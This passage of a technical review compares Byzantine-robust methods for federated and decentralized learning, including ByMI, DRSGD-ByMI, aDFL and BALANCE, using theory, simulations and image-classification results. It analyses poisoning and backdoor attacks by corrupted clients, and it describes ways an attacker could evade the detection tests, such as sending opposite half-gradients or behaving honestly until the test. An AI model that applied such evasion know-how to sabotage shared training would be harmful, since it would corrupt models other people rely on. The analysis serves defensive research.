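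Because normal scores are symmetric, the number of scores below −L is roughly the number of normal machines above L. Suppose that five corrupted machines score between 5 and 9 and fifteen normal ones score around zero, with 1.3 and 0.9 as their highest scores and −1.2 and −0.8 as their lowest. With a target of 0.2, the threshold is 1.2. For L just above 1.2, six scores lie above L and none lie below −L, so the ratio is 1/6. Any lower threshold would include the score of −1.2 and raise the ratio above 0.2. The server flags six machines, one of them normal.

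The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged machines that are normal. Qian and colleagues prove that if the scores of normal machines are exactly symmetric, this rate is at most α, regardless of the data's distribution or the number of parameters. Standard outlier tests instead compare each machine's score with a theoretical distribution, which is hard to determine when a model has many parameters.

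The 1 in the numerator makes the test conservative when there are few machines. Even with no large negative scores, the server must flag at least 1/α machines or none at all. With a target of 0.1, the minimum is ten, so the test could never find three corrupted machines among 100 without also flagging at least seven normal ones.

Scores are only approximately symmetric in practice, mainly because ĝ contains errors. If ĝ is off by a vector e, both factors of a normal machine's score contain the same error, which raises the score by ‖e‖² on average. With the coordinate-wise median and 20% of machines under feature corruption, this shift is about 0.7 standard deviations. Too few normal machines then have negative scores, and the server underestimates its false discoveries.

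Theorem 3.4's bound on the excess is at least of order √n times the error of ĝ. For the median, this product contains the term ϱ√p, which is 0.71 in the regression at ϱ = 0.1. For filtering, which weights the machines so that their gradients vary little in every direction, it contains √ϱ, or 0.32. Neither term shrinks as each machine collects more data, so the theorem guarantees the target rate only if the corrupted fraction tends to zero, the same restriction as in aDFL's Theorem 3.

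ByMI is better suited to small biases. The bias it needs to detect every corrupted machine shrinks as n grows, while Condition 6 requires a fixed minimum bias. The matrix Ω can also concentrate the test on one direction, and Qian and colleagues suggest the one in which the first-half gradients vary most. For the fault in a single coefficient, a corrupted machine's average score is less than two standard deviations above zero if all 50 coordinates count equally, but about 12 if Ω selects only the affected coordinate.

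The theory covers machines with bad data, but a machine that sends false gradients could exploit the symmetry. It could move g₁ far from the average and g₂ equally far in the opposite direction. Its score would then be large and negative, so the server wouldn't flag it and would count it as evidence of one false discovery. With a target of 0.1, the server would need at least 20 high scores before it could flag any machine whose score is smaller in magnitude than the false one. One such machine could therefore keep up to 19 machines with bad data from being flagged.

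### Testing neighbours without a server

DRSGD-ByMI is a version of ByMI for decentralized networks and shares two of its authors. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that existing robust rules always leave some error, because they keep including corrupted messages in the average or distort the normal ones. Their three-phase method removes the corrupted neighbours once and then trains without a robust rule.

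During the warm-up, the clients run an existing robust method such as BALANCE on part of their data. Each client then splits its held-out data in half, computes the gradient on each half at its current parameters, and sends both gradients to its neighbours. Every client scores its neighbours as in ByMI, using a robust average of the gradients it receives, and drops incoming links from those whose scores exceed its threshold. In the last phase, the clients train on all their data over the remaining links.

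Removing links unbalances the network, since client A may stop accepting messages from B while B still accepts messages from A. Some clients' gradients would then count more than others'. To correct this, the clients exchange a second set of numbers, which each client uses to compute its own long-run influence and then divides its gradient by that influence. A client with twice the usual influence therefore takes steps half as large. aDFL lacks this correction and relies on the network being nearly balanced.

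The threshold omits the 1 in ByMI's numerator. In the example with 20 machines, this would lower the threshold from 1.2 to 0.8 and flag a second normal machine. The change lets a client flag a single neighbour, but it removes ByMI's guarantee for small groups. If all of a client's neighbours are normal, the score furthest from zero is positive half the time, and the client then cuts at least one of them.

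This matters little with 75 neighbours, the average in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but a great deal with five. If one of a client's five neighbours is corrupted, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the four normal ones all have positive scores. With no negative score to keep the threshold high, the client then cuts all five links.

### Exact convergence and its conditions

The bound in Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 4.11 shrinks to zero as training continues. After K rounds of the last phase with m_g normal clients, the average squared gradient of the normal clients' joint loss is at most of the order of 1/√(m_g K), the usual rate for a network without corrupted clients. The theorem also covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. In the regression, exact convergence would mean reaching the oracle estimator, which still has sampling error.

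The result assumes that the normal clients form a connected network after the removals and no longer accept input from any corrupted client. A single missed link breaks this condition. With 150 clients, 30 of them corrupted, and half of all possible links present, normal clients have about 1,800 links to corrupted ones. If each test had a 99.9% chance of success, about two would still fail.

Theorem 4.6 gives conditions under which a client is likely to find all its corrupted neighbours. Their biases must stand out from the noise, and the client must also have either a lot of data or enough corrupted neighbours. To meet the data condition, it needs more held-back observations than the square of its number of normal neighbours, so a client with 60 normal neighbours would need more than 3,600. Otherwise, the number of corrupted neighbours must be at least of the order of log n, a condition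 that a client with only one doesn't meet.

The guarantee that the normal clients stay connected is also designed for very large networks. Under the theorem, a client with few corrupted neighbours removes at most 2(log m)³ normal ones, where m is the number of clients. For m = 150 this limit is 252, which is more than the whole network. If half of all possible links exist, the connectivity result applies only from about 5,000 clients. As with aDFL's range for λ, the experiments can succeed well outside these conditions, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

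In the simulations, detection became less reliable once 30% or more of the clients were corrupted. A plausible cause is the error in the robust average, which grows with the corrupted fraction and makes the normal scores less symmetric. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some clients may have had mostly corrupted neighbours, but this is less plausible because the chance of it in their network at 30% corruption is about one in a million per client.

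Unlike aDFL, this method doesn't rely on a corrupted client to restrain itself, because the client's neighbours decide whether to use what it sends. But in both methods each client computes its gradient at its own parameters, so a corrupted client that has converged to its own optimum reports a small gradient and can pass either test. The proofs again cover only clients whose data come from the wrong distribution. A Byzantine client could use the trick of opposite half-gradients to keep its links, then send its neighbours anything in the last phase, when they use plain averaging.

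Because the test takes place only once, an attacker could also pass it by behaving honestly until then. In the image experiments the warm-up ends after 30 or 100 of 500 rounds, so an attacker like the one described earlier, which behaves honestly for the first 50 rounds, would pass a test at round 30. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeated tests could handle clients whose behaviour changes. They also assume that all normal clients' data have the same distribution, and list different distributions as another open problem. A normal client with unusual features could therefore fail the test and lose its links permanently, whereas in aDFL it can regain its weight at the next stage.

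## Simulations in which the true parameter is known

In a simulation the researchers choose θ0, so they can measure how far each client's final parameters are from it. With real data they can usually measure only prediction error, which is far less sensitive. In the regression of Wu and colleagues, a client with parameters θ predicts new responses with an average squared error of 1 + ‖θ − θ0‖², where the 1 comes from noise that no model can predict. Under plain averaging, model-parameter corruption on 10% of the clients raises the squared parameter error about eleven-fold, from 0.005 to about 0.055, but raises the prediction error by only about 5%, from 1.005 to 1.055.

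Wu and colleagues' simulations are the only ones here that test all three corruptions in decentralized training. Qian and colleagues use synthetic data more narrowly, to test whether a server can identify the corrupted machines.

### Seven methods on two networks

For each corrupted fraction ϱ, Wu and colleagues pick the corrupted clients at random from the 100, alter all their data in one of the three ways, and train. They repeat this 20 times per setting and plot the logarithm of the average squared error against ϱ, with confidence bands. They compare these methods:

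- plain averaging
- BRIDGE-M and BRIDGE-T, which use the median and the trimmed mean
- SLBRN-M and SLBRN-T, two variants of a method from Zhang and Wang's 2024 paper, which is also one of the sources for the corruptions
- ClippedGossip
- aDFL, with λ chosen by cross-validation

For ClippedGossip they cite Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's 2021 paper, which is about training with a server, rather than the later paper by He and colleagues that adapted clipping to networks, so it is somewhat unclear which version they ran. This matters because the results depend heavily on how the client sets the clipping radius.

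The main network is a directed circle, in which each client receives from the next D clients, with D equal to 5 or 30. The other is an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which each pair of clients has a two-way link with probability q, independently of the other pairs.

The error measure covers only normal clients. In the three-client example from the first section, where the normal clients settled at 0.91 and the corrupted one at 0.18, it would be (2 − 0.91)² = 1.19, compared with 1.90 if averaged over all three clients. Excluding corrupted clients is reasonable because nobody expects a client to get a good model from reversed data. With a small learning rate, excluding them makes little difference because all the clients end up close together.

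### Errors as the corrupted fraction rises

Wu and colleagues report that on the circle, the error of every method except aDFL rises significantly with ϱ. The robust methods do better than plain averaging, and aDFL has the smallest error. Wu and colleagues describe this as a general pattern across the three corruptions and don't rank the corruptions by harm. They plot the errors and give no numerical values in their discussion, so the sizes below are calculated from the definitions.

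For plain averaging, the pooled errors calculated earlier agree with the reported rise. On a logarithmic scale, they predict parallel curves, a factor of eight apart, for bit-flipping and model-parameter corruption. They also predict that the curve for out-of-distribution features flattens and crosses the bit-flipping curve.

The median gets worse as ϱ increases because more corrupted values on one side push it further into the tail of the normal clients' values. In a fully connected network, its distance from the normal clients' mean grows from 0.14 standard deviations at ϱ = 0.1 to 0.97 at ϱ = 0.4, so its squared bias increases by a factor of almost 50. The squared bias of plain averaging under bit-flipping increases by a factor of 16 over the same range, although it is much larger throughout.

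The flat curve for aDFL is easy to explain when few clients are corrupted. At ϱ = 0.2 and λ = 2, a single weighted stage that starts from plain training leaves a squared bias of about 0.001 or less under each corruption, well below the sampling error. Even the oracle estimator's error rises with ϱ, from 0.0050 with no corrupted clients to 0.0084 at ϱ = 0.4, because fewer normal clients remain, but this increase would hardly show on a logarithmic plot.

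With many corrupted clients, one stage isn't enough:

| Calculated squared error at ϱ = 0.4, apart from sampling error | Bit-flipping | Model-parameter corruption | Out-of-distribution features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 6.4 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| Median in a fully connected network | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| aDFL after one weighted stage, λ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

At this point aDFL would beat the median only under bit-flipping. A second stage would remove nearly all the remaining error under bit-flipping and feature corruption, and reduce it to about 0.01 under model-parameter corruption. So aDFL needs several stages, a larger λ or a better starting estimate to have the smallest error at such high fractions.

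In the cross-validation, averaging the score over all clients' held-out data would, as noted earlier, favour λ = 0, which is plain averaging. aDFL did much better than that, so Wu and colleagues probably used a different score or held-out data without the corruption. Which of these they used would matter a great deal in a real network, where nobody can set aside data known to be clean.

### Why more neighbours help

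The robust methods had smaller errors with 30 neighbours than with 5. Wu and colleagues explain this by saying that more information can pass between clients, which is true but probably isn't the main reason. If it were, plain averaging should benefit too, and according to the calculation it hardly does. With α = 0.01 and bit-flipping on 10% of the clients, five neighbours already bring the clients to within a mean squared distance of 0.001 of the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate itself has a squared error of 0.40, which adding neighbours would not reduce.

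A more likely reason is that some clients with five neighbours have at least three corrupted ones. On a directed circle, a single such client can lead to displaced values at every client. Suppose client m receives from clients m + 1 to m + 5 and takes the median of their values. If three of the five values are displaced in the same direction, the median that client m sends out is displaced too. Client m − 1 receives from client m instead of client m + 5, so at least three of its five values are also displaced. The same applies to client m − 2, and so on around the circle.

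When the displaced values return to the corrupted clients, those clients add to the error, and values across the network drift until the normal clients' gradients balance the error. A single local majority of corrupted clients can therefore affect every client.

With 100 clients and D = 5, a corrupted majority occurs somewhere on the circle in about 30% of random placements at ϱ = 0.1 and about 90% at ϱ = 0.2. With D = 30, it is extremely unlikely at either fraction. This also affects how to read the averages. At ϱ = 0.1, about six of the 20 repetitions would contain a corrupted majority and the other 14 would not, so the average error of the median would mix two quite different outcomes. (A client that includes its own value in the median is somewhat better protected.)

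aDFL doesn't depend on local majorities if it starts from plain training. This is the clearest advantage of the method, and a sparse circle is a good place to demonstrate it. It is also an especially bad network for the median, since neighbouring clients there share most of their senders.

### SLBRN and the other networks

Neither version of SLBRN converged on the directed circle, so Wu and colleagues leave both out of the results for that network. They don't give a cause in the main text. The failure could come from the one-way links, the settings or the method itself, so it is weak evidence about how SLBRN handles corrupted data. Without SLBRN, aDFL is compared with four methods on the circle, one of which is plain averaging.

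The results on the Erdős–Rényi graph show similar patterns, as the theory predicts for plain averaging. When links work in both directions, each client splits its weight equally among its neighbours and α is small, a client's long-run influence is proportional to its number of links. A corrupted client with ten links therefore has twice the influence on the shared estimate of one with five. The pooled error then depends on the corrupted clients' share of the links instead of their share of the clients. With random placement the two shares are equal on average, but the share of links varies between repetitions. On the circle every client has the same influence, so the corrupted clients' share is always exactly ϱ.

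Wu and colleagues also ran simulations in which each client draws its features from a different normal distribution. This is a useful test because aDFL gives too little weight to normal clients with large features. They ran further simulations with two more realistic networks, two more complex kinds of data corruption, and corruption that changes during training, and report that aDFL remained robust and effective in all of them.

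The test in which corruption changes over time is the hardest of these to interpret without knowing when the changes occur. aDFL computes a client's weight at the start of each stage and keeps it until the next. A client whose data become corrupted just after the weight is computed keeps a high weight for the whole stage, while one whose data become corrupted just before gets a low weight immediately. The results therefore depend as much on the number and length of the stages as on the fault.

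### Finding corrupted machines in synthetic data

Qian and colleagues test ByMI, the score that a server computes from two half-sample gradients, on 1,000 worker machines with 200 observations each. They set the target false discovery rate at 10% and repeat each simulation 500 times. They record the false discovery rate, the share of corrupted machines that the server flags, and the share of runs in which it flags all of them.

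Their first simulation has no regression. The machines estimate the mean of p-dimensional data, which is zero on normal machines. On 5% of the machines, or 50 of them, the mean is shifted by b·log(p) in a direction with only positive coordinates, and the data vary less than normal. The results for b = 0.15 depend on which robust average the server uses to centre the scores:

| Robust average | p | Flagged machines that are normal | Corrupted machines flagged | Runs with all 50 flagged |
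|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 50 | 9.5% | 97.7% | 39.4% |
| Filtering, scores along one direction | 50 | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 50 | 10.0% | 95.7% | 20.8% |
| Radon point | 50 | 10.3% | 95.6% | 18.8% |
| Filtering | 100 | 9.6% | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| Filtering, scores along one direction | 100 | 9.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 100 | 10.3% | 96.6% | 27.6% |
| Radon point | 100 | 10.6% | 96.8% | 28.6% |

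The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, and the Radon point is another robust centre. All the versions stay close to the 10% target. The figures in the last column are much lower because there are 50 corrupted machines. If the server finds each one with probability 0.977, independently of the others, it finds all 50 with probability 0.977⁵⁰, or 31%.

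The version that scores machines along one direction does best because the shift is the same, or nearly the same, on all corrupted machines. With p = 50, a corrupted machine's average score is about five times the standard deviation of a normal machine's score when all coordinates are counted, and roughly 20 times when only the shared direction is used. If the corrupted machines erred in unrelated directions, the server would have no single direction to score along, and most of this advantage would disappear.

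Krum and FABA, two older methods that rank machines by distance, had false discovery rates far above 10%. This is partly because they flag a fixed number of machines, which Qian and colleagues set at 1.2 times the true number of corrupted ones. With 50 corrupted machines, they flag 60, so even a perfect ranking would include 10 normal machines, a false discovery rate of 17%. RMDP-BH, an outlier test that calculates its threshold from a theoretical distribution, is a fairer comparison. Its false discovery rate was slightly too high for p = 50 and slightly too low for p = 100, and it found fewer corrupted machines than ByMI.

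### ByMI on the regression faults

The second simulation uses the two regression faults described earlier: a wrong parameter that lacks three of the ten ones, and shifted features with 1 added to every response. There are 100 features, and 100 of the 1,000 machines are corrupted. In Qian and colleagues' box plots, filtering keeps the share of false discoveries in an acceptable range around the target for both faults. The share is slightly too high with the geometric median, which also finds fewer corrupted machines. The older methods have many more false discoveries.

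A calculation shows that model-parameter corruption is harder to detect than out-of-distribution features. The server computes the gradients at θ = 0, where a corrupted machine's average score is the squared distance between its expected gradient and a normal machine's. This average is 3 for model-parameter corruption and about 8.4 for out-of-distribution features, while a normal machine's score has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Most of the 8.4 comes from the 1 added to the responses, so it isn't evidence that shifted features alone are easy to detect.

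These tests measure detection, not the final error of the regression, but the effect of missed machines on that error can be estimated. If the server removes 90 of the 100 machines with a wrong parameter, along with 10 normal ones, then 10 of the 900 machines left are corrupted. Pooling the data from all 900 causes a squared bias of 3 × (10/900)², or about 0.0004, while the sampling error is about 0.0006. Missing a tenth of the corrupted machines would therefore raise the total error by roughly two-thirds, even though the server had removed 99% of the squared bias.

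Missed detections matter more without a server, because DRSGD-ByMI, Zhang and colleagues' decentralized version of ByMI, is guaranteed to converge exactly only if it misses none. If it detected 97.7% of corrupted links, the rate in the first ByMI simulation, it would miss about 41 of the 1,800 in their 150-client network.

Each client also has fewer scores for setting its threshold. In the first ByMI simulation, the server flags about 54 machines, so at a 10% target its threshold can leave four scores in the negative tail. A client with 75 neighbours, 15 of them corrupted, can leave only one. Its estimate of the number of false discoveries then depends on one or two neighbours, and clients will vary a lot in how many normal links they cut.

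### Faults and settings chosen by the methods' authors

Wu and colleagues tested aDFL, and Qian and colleagues tested ByMI, with faults, sample sizes and settings for the competing methods that they chose themselves. This is normal in methodological research, but it affects how much we can conclude from the rankings. Qian and colleagues vary the shift b only between 0.14 and 0.16, a narrow range in which ByMI finds most corrupted machines. Wu and colleagues use corruptions whose gradient biases are 3 to 25 times the length of a normal client's gradient noise, which suits aDFL because it weights clients by the length of their gradients. A milder fault, such as the error in a single coefficient considered earlier, would have been a harder test.

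Feature corruption is also less of a threat than its inclusion among the three corruption types suggests, because centring each client's data removes almost all the damage. In a simulation with centred data, plain averaging would probably do about as well against this corruption as any robust method, and better than some.

Linear regression is a favourable case for any method that uses gradients. It has a single best parameter, and a client with reversed responses has a large gradient at that parameter because no linear model can fit both its data and everyone else's. A large neural network may be able to fit both, at least on the training examples, if the wrongly labelled images differ from the correctly labelled ones. The corrupted client's gradient would then shrink during training, making the client harder to detect from its gradient.

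In all three types of corruption, the corrupted clients do not adapt to the defence. They use the same bad data regardless of their weight or which neighbours accept their messages. An attacker who knew the defence's rule could instead choose a fault just small enough to keep most of its weight.

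## Experiments on image classification

A neural network for images has no known true parameter, so these experiments measure how often the normal clients' models misclassify test images. Wu and colleagues test corrupted data, while Fang and colleagues test both corrupted data and false messages. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues mainly test false messages, as does *Distributional and Byzantine Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Zhang, Xu and Tian, 2025).

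| Study | Images and model | Clients | Graph | Corrupted fraction ϱ | Labels held by each client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST digits with LeNet5, CIFAR-10 photographs with a pretrained VGG16 | 50 | Directed circle or Erdős–Rényi | Varies | A random mix, or only some classes |
| Fang and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces, smiling or not), with a small convolutional network | 20 | 10 neighbours each | 0.2 | Mostly one class (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) |
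| Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues | MNIST, with a small convolutional network | 20 | Ring, 8 nearest neighbours each | 0.1 | A random mix |
| Zhang, Xu and Tian | Fashion-MNIST, with softmax regression | 12 | Each pair linked with probability 0.7 | 0.17 | A random mix, or four classes |

Fang and colleagues report the error of the worst normal client, averaged over ten runs, while the other papers report the average over normal clients. On MNIST, the worst client's error is 10% under plain averaging without corruption, and 29% if every client trains alone. If an aggregation rule leaves a client with more than 29% error, that client would have done better training alone. Random guessing among ten classes gives 90% error.

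### Wrong labels

The results for label-flipping seem to conflict. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where each client holds only some of the classes, the competing methods become significantly less accurate as ϱ rises or clients have fewer neighbours, while aDFL stays close to the oracle. (They describe the network as a directed circle, but their plots vary the link probability, so it must be the Erdős–Rényi graph.) In Fang and colleagues' MNIST test, by contrast, plain averaging has 10% error with label-flipping on 20% of the clients, and none of the eight other rules loses more than two points.

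Fang and colleagues' MNIST version is very mild. It relabels only 3s, as 5s, and two of the 20 clients hold 80% of the 3s, so most corrupted clients have few to relabel. If the four corrupted clients are chosen at random, they include neither of these two about 63% of the time, and then only about 4% of the 3s are mislabelled. Mislabelled 3s outnumber correct ones only if both of those clients are corrupted, which has a 3% chance. As noted earlier, a classifier's accuracy suffers little while the correct label remains the most common one.

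Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues reverse the order of all ten labels on only two of 20 clients. They report accuracy separately for normal clients with zero, one and two corrupted neighbours, in groups of five, ten and three clients. Under plain averaging, the groups score 97.5%, 97.1% and 92.3%, compared with 97.5%, 96.9% and 94.6% without corrupted clients. The last group scores lowest even without corruption, and label-flipping lowers its accuracy by only about two more points. Nearly all the reported averages are consistent with testing each client on 300 images. With three clients in the group, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

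CelebA is a harder test because the corrupted clients reverse every label. Error rises from 10% to 16% with plain averaging, from 13% to 17% with the median, from 12% to 24% with the trimmed mean, and from 18% to 26% with Krum, which keeps the one model closest to the others. BALANCE does best, going from 10% to 12%. Plain averaging ends with a lower error than three well-known robust rules, as one would expect from Peng and colleagues' theory for training with a server.

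The gap is much wider when each client holds only three classes of MNIST digits. Label-flipping then raises the error from 10% to 18% with plain averaging, from 17% to 62% with the trimmed mean, and from 56% to 89% with the median. Only about a tenth of the test images are 3s, so misreading all of them would add about 10 points, and wrong labels cannot directly and fully explain the last two increases. The rest probably comes from these two rules, which become unstable when normal clients differ this much.

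aDFL has an advantage here because one flexible network can fit every normal client's images, which leaves large gradients only at the clients with flipped labels. But with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per client, a network as large as VGG16 could probably memorize the wrong labels too if training continued long enough, and aDFL would then lose its signal.

### Corrupted images

Wu and colleagues also test out-of-distribution images on both datasets, but their main text reports image results only for label-flipping. Fang and colleagues keep the labels but replace every feature with random noise that has a variance of 1,000 (a standard deviation of about 32), which is far more extreme than the 0.7X + V corruption in the regression simulations.

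Fang and colleagues apply the same corruption to a linear regression with 100 standard normal features, which shows why it can ruin a plain average. The curvature of a corrupted client's loss is about 1,000 instead of 1, and the parameter that minimizes it is zero because the noise is unrelated to the responses. With 20% of such clients, the pooled estimate would be 0.8/(0.8 + 200), or 0.4%, of the true parameter. The average squared prediction error would be about 2,500, and Fang and colleagues report a value above 100.

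On MNIST, the errors under this corruption are:

- 90% for plain averaging, Krum, UBAR and FLTrust
- 49% for the trimmed mean, 45% for the median and 30% for LEARN
- 11% for BALANCE and 10% for clipping

UBAR selects the nearest neighbours' models, then keeps only those with a lower loss than the client's own model. FLTrust keeps models that point in a similar direction to the client's own and rescales them to the same length. LEARN applies the trimmed mean over several exchanges per round.

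The ranking changes on Fashion-MNIST, where clipping, the median and the trimmed mean all reach 90% error while FLTrust has only 19%. The learning rate is 20 times higher there, which would make a client with such large features overshoot more but doesn't explain why FLTrust improves. Only BALANCE keeps its error within about one percentage point of its usual level on both datasets.

Zhang, Xu and Tian combine distribution shift with Byzantine clients. Their method trains each client on slightly worsened versions of its own examples so that the final model tolerates such shifts. They perturb the test data of a spam dataset rather than the training data of corrupted clients, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network can withstand clients with shifted images.

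### Reversed signs and random messages

In Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues' test, replacing θ with −θ only reduces the accuracy of plain averaging from 94.6% to 92.1% for clients with two malicious neighbours out of eight. If the normal models are similar, two reversed models halve the neighbours' average but don't change its direction. In a network with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) and no constant terms, halving every parameter shrinks all the class scores by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. The same reasoning applies to inner-product manipulation with a multiplier of 0.5, which leaves plain averaging at 93.4%. With a multiplier of 100, the average changes sign and accuracy drops to 10%.

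Zhang, Xu and Tian use a stronger reversal, −10θ, on two of 12 clients. When every client has the same mix of classes, the median reaches 79.7% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for plain averaging without an attack. When each client holds four classes, the median reaches 74.6%. If the attackers send zeros instead, the median's results are almost identical, at 79.8% and 74.8%. This fits the earlier calculation for the regression, where a false value outside the normal range affects the median only through which side it lies on. The median also moves further when the normal clients' values are more spread out, which explains the lower accuracy with four classes.

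Random messages are easy for most robust rules to handle because they lie far from all the other messages. In Fang and colleagues' MNIST test, malicious clients send random vectors with a variance of 200. Plain averaging fails completely, but no other rule's error rises by more than three points.

Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues find that the trimmed mean does no better against noise than plain averaging. They add noise with a mean and standard deviation of 0.1 to each parameter, and both rules end at 10.9% accuracy for clients with two malicious neighbours. This is almost certainly because the rule trims a tenth of the models at each end, which for eight models is 0.8 and rounds down to zero, so nothing is trimmed. The other two groups of clients also have nearly the same accuracy under both rules, 11.1% and 12.0%. With a server and 20 clients, a tenth is two models, the same as the number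 of malicious ones, and the trimmed mean reaches 98% accuracy. Fang and colleagues instead trim as many values at each end as the client has malicious neighbours, a number a real client wouldn't know.

Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues' own method, WFAgg, applies three filters. The first two compare the distance and direction of each received model with the median model, and the third looks for abrupt changes between rounds. A client uses a received model only if the model passes at least two filters. This combination helps against the noise. Clients with two malicious neighbours reach 14.2% accuracy with the direction filter alone and 94.9% with WFAgg. With a version built from two older filters, they reach 56.8% according to the paper's table but 46.8% according to its text.

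None of these four papers flips individual bits in stored parameters. Jiang and colleagues flip the tenth bit in their *FedGuard* experiments, but their setup uses a server. If the parameters are standard 32-bit numbers, this is a mild fault. Flipping the tenth bit changes a parameter's size by at most half if bits are counted from the most significant end, and by less than one part in 10,000 if they are counted from the least significant end.

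### Crafted messages

The "A Little Is Enough" attack, which keeps false models within the spread of the normal ones, has little effect in any of these tests. In Fang and colleagues' results, the largest increase in error is from 11% to 16%, for the trimmed mean. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues suggest that the attack works only when the normal models vary widely, and theirs don't.

Attacks that move the model further are much more damaging. Fang and colleagues use one designed to push the trimmed mean as far as possible from its correct value. It raises the error to 81% with the trimmed mean, 63% with the median and 91% with clipping, while the error stays at 11% with BALANCE and 14% with UBAR. The dissensus attack, which is designed to keep neighbours from agreeing, gives errors of 86% with the trimmed mean, 87% with the median, 91% with clipping, 10% with BALANCE and 23% with UBAR.

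The failure of clipping contradicts the results of He and colleagues, who devised both the dissensus attack and ClippedGossip and found that clipping worked well in all their tests. This may be because Fang and colleagues tested a different rule. They describe clipping as a limit on the length of each received model instead of on its difference from the client's own model. A client in their test has about two malicious neighbours, with a total weight of about 0.1. Under the rule as they describe it, these neighbours could each send −θ, the negative of the client's model, and move the client by 20% of its model's length every round. The original rule would limit this movement to a tenth of the clipping radius, which is small when normal clients nearly agree.

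Krum's results also conflict. It handles most false messages in Fang and colleagues' MNIST tests, but Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues find that inner-product manipulation with a small multiplier of 0.5 reduces it to 11.6% accuracy with one malicious neighbour and 10.2% with two. This is probably because their clients start from separate random parameters. Two independent random vectors of length r are about 1.4r apart. The malicious message is the average of many such vectors multiplied by −0.5, so it is close to zero and only slightly more than r from each of them. Krum therefore selects it as the most central model. With a server, all clients start each round from the same model, and Krum reaches 96.1% under the same attack.

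A similar problem appears in Zhang, Xu and Tian's experiment in which malicious clients send messages of zeros. Krum scores 82.2% when the clients have similar data, but 10% when each holds four classes. In the four-class case, the normal models are far apart, while the two malicious ones are identical.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal an attack that affects only chosen images. In a backdoor attack, malicious clients add a small pattern to copies of their images, give these copies a label of the attacker's choice, and scale up the resulting models before sending them. With FLTrust, the error on ordinary MNIST images stays at 10% under this attack, but the worst client's model assigns the attacker's label to 73% of the images with the pattern, compared with only 1% with BALANCE.

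### Results by method and corruption

The table gives each method's error without and with corruption, in percent. "Handled" means the error rises by at most three percentage points, and "failed" means it exceeds 29%, the error of clients training alone on MNIST in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Anything in between is "degraded". "Untested" means none of the four papers gives a usable figure.

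Most results are for MNIST and come from Fang and colleagues. The θ → −θ column and the WFAgg row come from Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues and are for clients with two malicious neighbours. The θ → −10θ column and the LPE-TSR row come from Zhang, Xu and Tian, who gave each client four classes and used plain averaging without an attack as the baseline. They also designed LPE-TSR, in which a client tests the models it receives on its own data, drops those that score no better than average, and gives the most weight to the best of the rest.

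| Method | Labels flipped | Images replaced by noise | θ → −θ | θ → −10θ | Random message | A Little Is Enough | Large crafted message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Handled, 10 → 10 | Failed, 10 → 90 | Handled, 5 → 8 | Untested | Failed, 10 → 90 | Handled, 10 → 13 | Failed, 10 → 91 |
| Median | Handled, 14 → 14 | Failed, 14 → 45 | Handled, 5 → 7 | Degraded, 18 → 25 | Handled, 14 → 15 | Degraded, 14 → 18 | Failed, 14 → 63 |
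| Trimmed mean | Handled, 11 → 12 | Failed, 11 → 49 | Untested | Degraded, 18 → 27 | Handled, 11 → 11 | Degraded, 11 → 16 | Failed, 11 → 81 |
| Krum | Handled, 10 → 12 | Failed, 10 → 90 | Handled, 6 → 6 | Handled, 18 → 18 | Handled, 10 → 10 | Handled, 10 → 10 | Degraded, 10 → 15 |
| Clipping | Handled, 10 → 10 | Handled, 10 → 10 | Untested | Untested | Handled, 10 → 11 | Handled, 10 → 10 | Failed, 10 → 91 |
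| FLTrust | Handled, 10 → 11 | Failed, 10 → 90 | Untested | Untested | Handled, 10 → 13 | Handled, 10 → 10 | Failed, 10 → 88 |
| UBAR | Handled, 14 → 14 | Failed, 14 → 90 | Untested | Untested | Handled, 14 → 14 | Handled, 14 → 14 | Handled, 14 → 14 |
| LEARN | Handled, 10 → 10 | Failed, 10 → 30 | Untested | Untested | Handled, 10 → 12 | Handled, 10 → 10 | Failed, 10 → 57 |
| BALANCE | Handled, 10 → 10 | Handled, 10 → 11 | Untested | Untested | Handled, 10 → 10 | Handled, 10 → 10 | Handled, 10 → 11 |
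| WFAgg | Handled, 5 → 4 | Untested | Handled, 5 → 4 | Untested | Handled, 5 → 5 | Handled, 5 → 5 | Handled, 5 → 5 |
| LPE-TSR | Untested | Untested | Untested | Handled, 18 → 18 | Handled, 18 → 18 | Handled, 18 → 19 | Untested |

The large crafted message for WFAgg is inner-product manipulation with a multiplier of 100, and for the others it is the attack designed against the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean counts as untested under θ → −θ because it trimmed nothing. aDFL is missing because Wu and colleagues plot its accuracy in their main text without giving the numbers.

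The gaps matter because each new method has been tested with only some kinds of client. Zhang, Xu and Tian's malicious clients hold no data, so LPE-TSR has not been tested against a client that trains properly on wrong labels. Such a client's model, unlike a random vector, may be nearly as accurate as a normal client's. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues give every client the same mix of digits, so their results don't show whether WFAgg's filters would remove a normal client with unusual classes. None of the papers compares aDFL with BALANCE or WFAgg. None tests model-parameter corruption on images, although one could imitate it by labelling a client's images with a different classifier.

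BALANCE's good result under label-flipping is also weak evidence of how well its filter works. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on label-flipped data may look benign, and they attribute the small effect to the attack being weak.

### Different labels and a client's own weight

For some rules, giving each client only three classes raises the error more than a typical attack does. With no corrupted clients, the median's error on MNIST rises from 14% to 56%, Krum's from 10% to 46% and UBAR's from 14% to 42%. Plain averaging, clipping, FLTrust, LEARN and BALANCE stay at 10%. With corruption, BALANCE's error reaches at most 14%.

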